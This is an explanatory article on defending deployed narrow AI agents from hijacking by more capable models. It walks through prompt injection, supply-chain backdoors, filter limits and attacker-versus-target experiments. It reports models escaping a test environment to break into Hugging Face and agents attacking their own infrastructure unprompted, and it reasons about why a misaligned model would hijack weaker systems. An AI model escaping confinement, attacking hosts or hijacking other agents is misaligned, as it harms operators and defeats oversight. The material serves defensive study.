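# Protecting deployed narrow AI systems from hijacking by a more capable AI

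## Deployed narrow AI systems and how they can be hijacked

A deployed narrow AI system is an AI model that an organisation uses, with limited permissions, for one limited task, such as sorting mail, answering customers, reviewing code or preparing payments. It may be a small, cheap model or a general one that the operator has confined to a single job. Hijacking it means making it serve an outsider's goal while it keeps its permissions.

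Security researchers first studied hijacking by human attackers. A harder case is a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, that hijacks weaker systems to pursue goals its developer did not intend. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

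### What a deployed system consists of

As a realistic example, suppose an accounting firm runs 2,000 invoice agents, one for each client. Every agent uses the same small language model, with a page of instructions from the firm on how to handle invoices. Each agent can read its client's mail, look up suppliers in a database and propose payments.

Such an agent has six parts: the model, the firm's instructions, the incoming content, the tools, the credentials and the host. The incoming content is the mail and its attachments, most of which strangers write. The tools are the mailbox reader, the supplier lookup and the payment form. The credentials are the passwords and access keys that let those tools act in the client's name. The host is the server and the ordinary software that feed text to the model and carry out the tool calls it outputs.

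The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions and passes the results back as text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes this as a loop of up to eight stages, from reading the request, through planning and choosing an action, to observing and reviewing the result. Simple agents skip some stages, and many agents keep a memory between sessions. A supplier record or an error message enters the model in the same way as an email does, so anyone who can edit the supplier database can put text into the model's input.

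Shahriar and colleagues also sort agents by authority, from level 0, which only makes recommendations, to level 3, which plans and carries out whole tasks with little or no human approval. An invoice agent that does the paperwork but needs approval before making a payment is at about level 2. The designer decides how much authority to grant, and the same model can run at any level, so the damage a hijacked agent can do depends partly on a choice separate from the model's capability.

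The 2,000 agents are a fleet, meaning many deployed systems that share a model, software, credentials or an operator. Fleets are normal in the industry. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a common pattern in which a few foundation models support a wide range of applications, so one model's vulnerabilities can affect many applications and their users. Sharing makes the invoice fleet affordable, but it also lets an attacker who can rent or download the same small model practise on a private copy for as long as it likes before sending anything to a client.

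### Instructions and data in one text

The best-known way to hijack a language model is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the model reads so that it follows them instead of its user or operator. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reported experiments by Riley Goodside in which a sentence given to OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate led it to write something else instead. The term dates from 2022, and Willison later credited it to someone else who had posted it four months before that article.

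In those first examples, the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a more serious threat. They studied applications that fetch web pages, documents or mail and add them to the model's input, and showed that a third party with no access to the application could plant instructions in that material for the model to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They argued that processing untrusted text with such a model resembles running a stranger's program.

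Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one continuous text, and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a well-written query can keep them separate. A language model makes no such distinction internally, so David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its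 privileges.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving dangerous advice. By NIST's definitions, the attacker in a jailbreak is the system's main user, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the main user is often the victim. The two can overlap, since planted text may use jailbreaking techniques. The difference is important for narrow systems because a planted request may be wrong only in its source and ask for something the system is meant to do. An invoice agent's job is to propose payments, for example, so training its model to refuse harmful requests does little to make it refuse a planted request for a payment.

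### Four entry points

The easiest way to hijack an agent is through the content it receives. The attacker needs no account or technical access, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, and an invoice agent must accept mail from strangers to do its job. According to Greshake and colleagues, an attacker could steal private data, commit fraud, produce false summaries, stop the system from working, and spread the injected text by having one mail assistant write to others. David C suggests that the harm is at most what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call. For one invoice agent, that means reading a client's mail and proposing any payment the form permits. The attacker's control usually ends with the task, unless the agent copies the planted text into a memory that it reads later.

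A second entry point is the fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples, and many providers sell it as an online service. The accounting firm might use it to teach its model from past invoices. NIST lists public fine-tuning services among the ways an attacker can gain control over a model's parameters, including to remove the safety behaviour its developer trained in. Anyone can do that to their own copy, but to reach the firm's agents, a hijacker would have to get into the firm's account or slip examples into its training set. A hijacker gains more this way than from a planted email, because the change is in the model itself. It persists from task to task, requires no suspicious text in the mail, and reaches all 2,000 agents at the next update.

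The model supply chain consists of the data, weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, packages and hosting from which a system is built before it reaches the operator. An attacker can tamper with these components before the operator receives them. NIST gives the example of datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy lapsed domains and change what the addresses deliver. An attacker can also publish a model that contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have found backdoors that survived later fine-tuning and safety training by the people who adopted the model. One tampered component can enter fleets at many firms, including firms unknown to the attacker, and show no visible effect until the trigger appears. However, the attacker cannot easily choose who adopts the component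 or what permissions they give it.

The fourth way in is through tools and infrastructure, where the hijacker may not need to fool the model. An attacker who controls the supplier database can give every agent a false bank account number, and each agent will then do its job correctly on bad data. One who steals the credentials can call the payment system directly, and one who takes over the host can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, for every agent it runs. The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other are also a growing target. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than thirty attack techniques into four domains, one of which covers weaknesses in these protocols.

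These routes require different skills. Planting text in an email takes mostly persuasion and persistence, while taking over a host takes conventional hacking. Human criminals tend to specialise, but a frontier model that is good at both could use one route to prepare for the other, for instance by hijacking a single agent to learn how the firm's servers are laid out. Guarding one entry point well can therefore leave the fleet about as exposed as before if the other three are easier to exploit.

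### Measuring how often attacks work

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its goal within its allowed number of attempts. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found a lack of comparable measures beyond it.

Much of the published evidence on prompt injection comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office with mail, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases. In the bank, which is close to the invoice example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill from a file, while an attacker plants text to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.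 Fixed code then checks the simulated bank's final state to see whether the money moved. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as judge, because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo's original scores are for 2024 models, but the benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists it as having over 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs with 13 models from six providers.

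Two of AgentDojo's design choices are especially useful for testing small models. It reports how many user tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking, and it checks whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goals when a user asks for them directly. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. They thought this unsurprising, since a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. A low attack success rate on the firm's small model might therefore reflect either resistance or incompetence, and incompetence would no longer protect the firm after an upgrade to a more capable model.

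An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Tests that use only fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence, can badly understate the risk from adaptive attacks, which change in response to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the gap on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that had done well against known attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Human testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks the testers had not used for practice.

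Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. When CAISI tried five attacker goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 25 tries would almost always have produced a success, so some goals must have stayed hard however often the attack ran. The risk is greater for a fleet. If a planted email works on an invoice agent once in a thousand tries and is sent to 2,000 agents, the probability of at least one success is about 86%, assuming the outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, because the agents share a model, so the same email is likely to fail on nearly all of them or work on nearly all of them. This makes a breach rarer but much bigger, and an attacker that keeps varying the email gets many chances to cause one.

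A public contest gives some support to this worry about shared weaknesses. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. One aim was to learn whether an attacker could hijack an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*). Some families of attack worked across models and settings. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. CAISI adds that success rates did not track capability uniformly, so a small model is not necessarily easy to hijack. Still, the finding about robustness suggests that an attacker could develop its methods on the most robust models it can find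 and then use them on less robust ones.

### Two tests of scaling

A defence for the invoice fleet has to keep working as attackers become more capable and the number of agents grows. Greater capability should give an attacker little advantage against it, the cost per agent should stay low, and breaching one agent should not give access to the others.

A filter that blocks known attack phrases fails against a more capable attacker. David C warns against such lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack, and a better writer will find more of them. In data, this failure would appear as a jump like the one from 11% to 81%. By contrast, if a rule in the payment software allows transfers only to bank accounts already on the supplier file, no email, however well written, can change what the rule permits. A capable attacker would have to target something else, perhaps whoever maintains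 the supplier file, or settle for making the agent overpay a real supplier.

A clerk who checks every proposed payment against the original order might stop most frauds. But if 2,000 agents each propose 30 payments a day, the firm has 60,000 to check, and it will either hire many more clerks or start approving payments without checking them. The number of agents also matters for credentials. If all 2,000 use one master key to the payment system, an attacker who extracts it from one agent gains the access of every agent. With a separate key for each client, the same theft exposes only one client, and software can issue the extra keys for almost nothing.

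## Theoretical arguments about capable attackers and weak targets

A defence needs to pass those tests only if a capable model would have a reason to attack narrow systems. The argument that it would has several steps, and critics have questioned most of them.

### Why a misaligned model might hijack weaker systems

Suppose a frontier model has come to seek more computing time than its developer allows. It can work out which servers to rent and how to set them up, but it has no money or account to pay from. Narrow systems have the kind of access it lacks. The accounting firm's invoice agents hold the keys to 2,000 mailboxes and can propose payments from 2,000 companies. Other narrow systems hold medical records or control pumps and switches. If these systems are also easier to manipulate than the people and servers around them, capturing a few would help with a wide range of goals, most of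 them unrelated to invoices.

Yoshua Bengio gives a general version of this reasoning in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argues that an autonomous system with a goal tends to form subgoals, and that control over its surroundings is useful for almost any goal. He adds that an AI system could copy itself onto any computer it can access, and that one that found serious cybersecurity weaknesses could cause a catastrophe. Bengio claims only that such a system could arise, and he agrees with his critics that this does not mean one will. He responds that researchers have not worked out how to align such systems well enough, and that a large difference in power could magnify a slight misalignment.

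Access may not be the bottleneck, because frontier models now work as agents and their users give them credentials directly. A misaligned model that can already spend its own user's money has less need of the accounting firm's money. Hijacking would still be useful to it, since a fleet of hijacked systems would have much broader permissions than a single user's, and a theft from a stranger's account would be harder to trace to the model.

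The argument also assumes that narrow systems are weaker than the attacker, but this probably matters less than whether they are exploitable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, describes training an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. The researchers used less than 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, and their opponent won 97% of its games against it. They knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. If modest attackers can beat strong systems, a small capability gap is no protection. A large gap may still help the attacker, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

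The same essay divides an attacker's ability into the computing power it can use on an exploit and its knowledge of the target, which ranges from a rough idea of the design to a full copy of the weights. A frontier model attacking the invoice agents could be strong in both, because it could download the small model they run on.

Even if a model could capture such systems, it might not gain much power from them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, would not be surprised if a few rogue AIs existed already, but he thinks they are probably not very good at what they do and would not last long without human help. He expects many more within a few years, but less catastrophe than people predict. "What coercive power will rogue AIs actually have?" he asks, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*. The blogger replies that the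 power would come from commandeering the software behind money transfers, electricity grids and air traffic control. These are valuable targets, but the blogger does not show that an AI could keep control of them, and a hijacked system stops being useful once someone notices and switches it off.

### Attacking the servers instead

A model that can hijack an invoice agent might also be able to break into the firm's servers, which hold everything the agents hold. It would then seem to have little reason to hijack the agents. Some evidence supports this objection. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes experiments the company ran in which agents doing routine tasks attacked the infrastructure they were running in, although nobody had prompted them to.

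One reply is that a hijacked agent, unlike an intruder on a server, does not have to hide, because it uses permissions it is supposed to have. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* illustrates this with a vignette about an electricity grid. A power surge overrides the safety limits at a power station, and a hospital loses electricity in the middle of operations. The lead engineer searches the logs for a cyberattack but finds no breach or malicious code. Months later, an audit finds that attackers had manipulated the AI system with carefully written prompts. Similarly, if an agent in the invoice fleet proposes a payment because of a planted email, the payment system records it like any other proposal.

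Another reply is that machine learning systems are easier to exploit than ordinary software. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that software security had improved so much that most attackers could not find a remote flaw in a major operating system, while machine learning systems were often "alarmingly easy" to exploit. However, that comparison dates from 2023 and was about human attackers. The difference in difficulty would be smaller for a frontier model that is good at hacking.

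The objection shows that a capable model would not need to hijack narrow AI systems, but the model might still do so wherever that is the easiest route into an organisation. Hijacking agents through the content they read should be most attractive at organisations that maintain their servers well but let their agents read mail from strangers, as many careful firms do.

### Weak systems in long plans

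Critics can also argue that weak systems are unreliable tools for an attacker. A small model may misinterpret the attacker's instructions, lose track of them after one task, or lack the skill to carry them out, as Debenedetti and colleagues saw with the weaker models of 2024. The chance of failure grows with each step in a plan. If ten hijacked systems must each complete one step, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 11% of the time.

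But the attacker can do the planning itself and ask each target for a single step that it already performs well. An invoice agent can forward an email containing a password without understanding the plan. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats prompt injection as the first stage of a longer operation, comparable to the Stuxnet and NotPetya malware campaigns, in which the attacker gains a foothold and then expands its privileges. The attacker can also retry. With three independent tries at each step, the plan above works about 92% of the time if nobody notices the failures.

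The objection is partly right, because captured narrow systems are poor at tasks that need sustained judgement or heavy computing. A server that runs a small language model usually cannot run a frontier model, so capturing 2,000 invoice agents would add little to the attacker's reasoning capacity. These systems are useful to an attacker almost entirely because of their permissions, which the operator sets.

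### What cheap filters cannot do

Many operators would use a filter, a second program that reads each email before the agent does and blocks the dangerous ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on such filters. For any source of innocent prompts varied enough that individual prompts are hard to guess, there is a language model that can be made to produce harmful output by prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Generating these harmful prompts takes about as much computing as generating the innocent ones.

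"Cannot tell them apart" has a precise meaning here. For every filter F that is fast enough to fall under the theorem,

|Pr[F blocks a harmful prompt] − Pr[F blocks an innocent prompt]| ≈ 0.

A filter of this kind that blocked 99% of the harmful prompts would therefore block about 99% of the innocent ones as well.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to open, and using more computers in parallel does not open them sooner. Cryptographers proposed the first candidate in 1996, and recent versions depend on a problem that may be hard even for quantum computers.

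A companion theorem covers filters that check a model's outputs. For every language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and produces outputs that are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues also found barriers for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

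The theorem about prompts matters to fleet operators because they want cheap filters. If each of the 2,000 invoice agents receives 50 emails a day, the filter has to read 100,000 emails a day, and the firm will want each reading to cost a small fraction of what the agent's own reading costs. A filter that uses much less compute than the model may miss something the model can work out from the same text.

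Even so, the theorem shows only that some model exists for which fast filters fail, not that any particular filter is bad. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and there is no evidence that the firm's small model resembles it. To show that the firm's filter is bad, someone would have to find emails that get past it and hijack the agent. To argue that their result is relevant, Ball and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which a thief took more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a type of flaw that had seemed to be of only theoretical interest. That case shows that contrived flaws are sometimes exploited in practice, but not how often.

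Narrow systems also have a way around the limit on prompt filters. Because the invoice model is small, the firm may be able to run a filter that is as slow as the model or slower, which the theorem does not cover. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, and might as well be used in the model's place. Their objection has less force here because they were considering an untrusted model, while the accounting firm mainly distrusts its mail. However, a larger filter may itself be a language model reading hostile text, and so be open to prompt injection.

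Ball and colleagues point out that their theorem about outputs matters only where harm is hard to recognise. It is no argument against a fixed rule that payments may go only to accounts on the supplier file, because compliance is easy to check. A subtle slant in the agent's summary of a contract dispute is much harder to detect.

Later theoretical work suggests that a defender can gain by using more compute on each message. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, 2025) constructed a task for which, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can defeat any fixed model of limited size that the defender publishes. A defender that does extra computation after receiving each batch of inputs can withstand attackers that use about as much compute as it used for training. The extra computation is only about the square root of that amount. This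 is another existence result about an artificial task. The extra computation in the proof is also a separate, certified calculation, so the result does not establish that a model becomes safer by reasoning for longer.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions of the prompt theorem for models that cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. In those versions, no efficient filter works, whether it is faster or slower than the model. An ordinary model has no such key, but a model that someone tampered with before the firm obtained it might have one.

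*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already studied this threat from suppliers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to applicants.

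"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a bank may be unable to discover a backdoor in a loan classifier it gets from a supplier. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the supplier can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient algorithm will find even one input on which the tampered and honest versions differ. This requires only secure digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool. Someone who has seen applications doctored to trigger the backdoor still cannot make new ones without the supplier's secret key. The backdoor can be undetectable even if the bank has the full weights and the training data, but that proof covers only certain simple networks. It also assumes that two problems, one about lattices and one about finding a sparse pattern hidden in noise, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

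This is also an existence result, so it does not show that any given supplier has planted a backdoor. It is more worrying than the filter theorem in one respect, because an attacker who plants a backdoor builds the model and can choose a construction that the theorem covers. The filter theorem matters in practice only if someone deploys a model like the one in its proof, which an honest developer has no reason to build.

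The bank could try to remove a backdoor by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the theory towards networks that people use. The researchers planted backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers and proved that distinguishing a backdoored classifier from a harmless version with random noise in its weights is as hard as the sparse-pattern problem. Three published detectors did little better than guessing. The tampering lowered accuracy on a standard set of images by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, so a buyer who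 knew the original's accuracy might become suspicious.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger form of secrecy for some deep networks: even unlimited computing power would barely help the inspector. The networks must start with a fixed random layer, and the later layers must keep differences between inputs within bounds. They also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can do more than the key's owner, so being undetectable does not make a backdoor valuable. An extension to language models exists, but they describe it as far too inefficient for practical use.

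A hijacker who can only slip examples into a training set is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker cannot protect a trigger cryptographically if the model learns the rule for recognising it only from the labels on the training examples. If training on m labelled examples taught the model the rule, a defender with m labelled examples of its own can run the same training and learn the rule too. The firm would first have to obtain emails that set off the backdoor, which is rarely difficult once an attacker uses it. Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing the trigger, not to detecting or removing the backdoor.

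It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Each try uses three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many tries is almost always right. Corrupting the answer for one particular x and y has little effect, because the program almost never receives that pair.

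The method requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, regardless of the model's internals. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, or to certain logical functions such as shallow decision trees. They also proved that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. The method might work for a model that predicts late payments from a few numbers, but almost certainly not for an agent that reads emails, because nobody knows how to replace an email with several random ones whose correct interpretations can be combined to give the correct interpretation of the original.

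### Repeated attempts and shared failure

The theorems ask whether an attack can exist. An operator also needs to know how often attacks will succeed when an attacker makes many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

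If, for illustration, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the chance of at least one success is 39% over 1,000 attempts and 99% over 10,000. To keep the overall risk from 10,000 attempts to 1%, the firm would have to reduce p to about one in a million, which is 500 times lower. AI attackers make this problem worse because a program can easily write 10,000 different emails.

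The formula treats attempts as independent, but agents that share a model tend to fail together. Suppose the attacker sends the same planted email to all 2,000 invoice agents. The table compares fully independent outcomes with the opposite extreme, in which the email works on every agent or on none.

| One email to 2,000 agents, p = 0.05% | Independent outcomes | Fully shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|
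| Chance that at least one agent is hijacked | 63% | 0.05% |
| Average number hijacked | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that more than ten are hijacked | About 1 in 100 million | 0.05% |

The average loss is the same in both columns, so a firm that tracks only averages would not see the difference. If outcomes are independent, the firm should expect single incidents at a steady rate, which it can investigate and perhaps insure against. If outcomes are shared, it will probably see nothing for a long time and then lose every client's mailbox on the same day. If the attacker writes 1,000 different emails and sends each one to the whole fleet, and the emails succeed or fail independently, the 39% from the formula becomes the chance of losing all 2,000 agents. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because clients' mailboxes differ and language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

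Assuming independence also ignores differences between targets. Suppose one agent in twenty falls for 1% of planted emails and the others never fall for any. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 emails to a randomly chosen agent succeeds is now about 5% instead of 99%. An average success rate can therefore overstate the danger a persistent attacker poses to a typical target.

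Defenders can also react to failed attempts. If 1% of failed attempts lead someone at the firm to notice and shut the campaign down, an attacker with p = 0.05% succeeds before that happens only about 5% of the time, however many emails it plans to send. Noticing a small share of failures therefore greatly reduces the attacker's chance of success, as long as the failures happen where the firm can see them and not on the attacker's private copy of the model.

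Practice also changes p. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that an attacker with several tries is much more dangerous than one with a single try, because it can adapt. The team's opponent, trained against KataGo, won only about 3% of its games against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. But a human player on the team used the same strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, often beat Leela Zero.

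That result bears on whether the firm could protect itself by using several different models, and Gluch and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that it could. They studied tasks in which every input has one correct label, and proved that each such task that is learnable within certain limits has a universal attack, a universal defence, or both. The attack has computing budget S and fools every defender whose budget is well below √S, using inputs that those defenders cannot tell from ordinary ones. The defence has budget S and withstands every attacker whose budget is well below √S. Where the universal attack exists, switching between weak models does not help.

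The theorem does not establish which case applies to reading invoices, and it requires a much larger gap in compute than the firm is likely to face. If the attacker's budget is a trillion operations, the theorem covers only defenders with fewer than about a million, but a small deployed model probably uses only hundreds or thousands of times less compute than a frontier model. The Go results are closer to the firm's situation. They suggest that running half the agents on a different model would make one email less likely to hijack all 2,000, but that an attacker who had beaten one model would find the other easier to beat.

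## Experiments in which stronger models attack weaker ones

The theorems and the Go matches don't show how much being more capable than its target helps a language model attack it. Since 2025, researchers have measured this by having language models attack each other. The experiments mostly test attacks through the text the target reads. Because people chose the goals in all of them, they are evidence about whether a capable model could hijack the invoice agents, but not about whether it would try.

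### The capability gap in jailbreaking

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests from a standard list, with up to 25 tries per request. Each attacker used several published methods, and the researchers counted the most successful one. All the attackers were open models, which the researchers first retrained to remove their refusals, because a safety-trained model often declines to attack and would then seem less capable than it is.

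MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, served as the measure of general capability. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

To compare the two sides, the researchers converted each score s into log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and defined the capability gap as

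δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

For each target they then fitted a line:

logit(attack success rate) = kδ + b.

A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentages, nearly flat when the attacker is far behind or far ahead and steep in between. The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

For example, the strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62 (0.49 in log-odds), and the researchers assumed a score of 0.898 (2.18 in log-odds) for a human tester. If that attacker targets a model with the human tester's score, the gap is −1.69, the line gives 1.73 × (−1.69) − 0.79 = −3.71, and the predicted success rate is 2.4%. If the two models swap roles, the gap is +1.69 and the prediction rises to 89%. For two equally capable models, the prediction is 31%. A frontier model attacking the invoice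 agents would be on the side of this curve that favours the attacker.

Four early Meta models, Llama 2 in three sizes and the smaller Llama 3, resisted much stronger attackers far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training explains this, because Llama 2 had a reputation for refusing innocent requests and the small Llama 3 had apparently been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A small model can therefore hold out against a much stronger one if its developer works to make it resistant, though this may make it less useful, and the study tried only four attack methods.

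The curve probably does not apply directly to the invoice agents, because it measures jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. A more capable target may be better at noticing harmful requests, but that helps little against a planted request for an ordinary payment. The researchers also warn that an exam score may poorly predict attacking skill if someone trains a weak model specifically to attack. By August 2025, automated jailbreaking was close to its ceiling. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reported an overall success rate of 97% for four reasoning models attacking nine widely used models.

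### Stronger attackers in prompt injection

The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026). The paper introduces 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a user and one tool's reply contains planted text. The attacker always tries to get the agent to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's blood pressure. Fixed code checks whether the agent called the right tool with the right details.

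The researchers chose harmless goals because a model that has been fooled by planted text may still refuse to delete files or leak passwords. With a harmless goal, the test measures only whether the model ignores instructions from the wrong source, which is what matters for an invoice agent.

The attacker was 16 copies of one model, working in eight teams that shared notes and results. Together they had up to 320 tries per scenario. The researchers switched off all filters and other defences outside the target model. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

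| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
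| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, and in 34% when the much more capable Gemini 4 Argon attacked with the same number of tries. The three Flash models were about equally good at attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, and with 100 scenarios the small differences between them could be chance. An operator who had tested an agent against each new Flash model would have seen little change in its resistance before the sharp drop against Argon.

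Argon was also by far the best defender in the study. None of the Flash models hijacked it within 150 tries. Against a swarm of its own copies, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 tries and in 66% at the full budget.

The last three rows are the most worrying for anyone who runs a fleet on downloaded models. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are open-weight models that do well on general benchmarks, yet they resisted almost no attacks, even from the weakest attacker. They were not weak attackers, though. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each hijacked Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, slightly more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Skill at attacking seems to be separate from resistance to attack.

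In the runs above, the attackers began each scenario with a fixed collection of approaches from earlier practice. The researchers also tried starting with an empty collection and adding to it after each success. In this setup, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in only 5% of scenarios. The same change helped the weaker attacker much less, lowering resistance from 73% to 61%. An attacker working through 2,000 similar mailboxes could learn this way.

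The attacker also had the advantage of seeing how the target responded to every attempt. The sender of an email usually cannot see this, although a private copy of the target's model would provide much of the same information. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Google's outside defences on, in which GLM-5.3, allowed 25 tries, hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. That is far fewer than in the table, but the attacker, the scenarios and the number of tries were all different, so the defences may explain only part of the difference.

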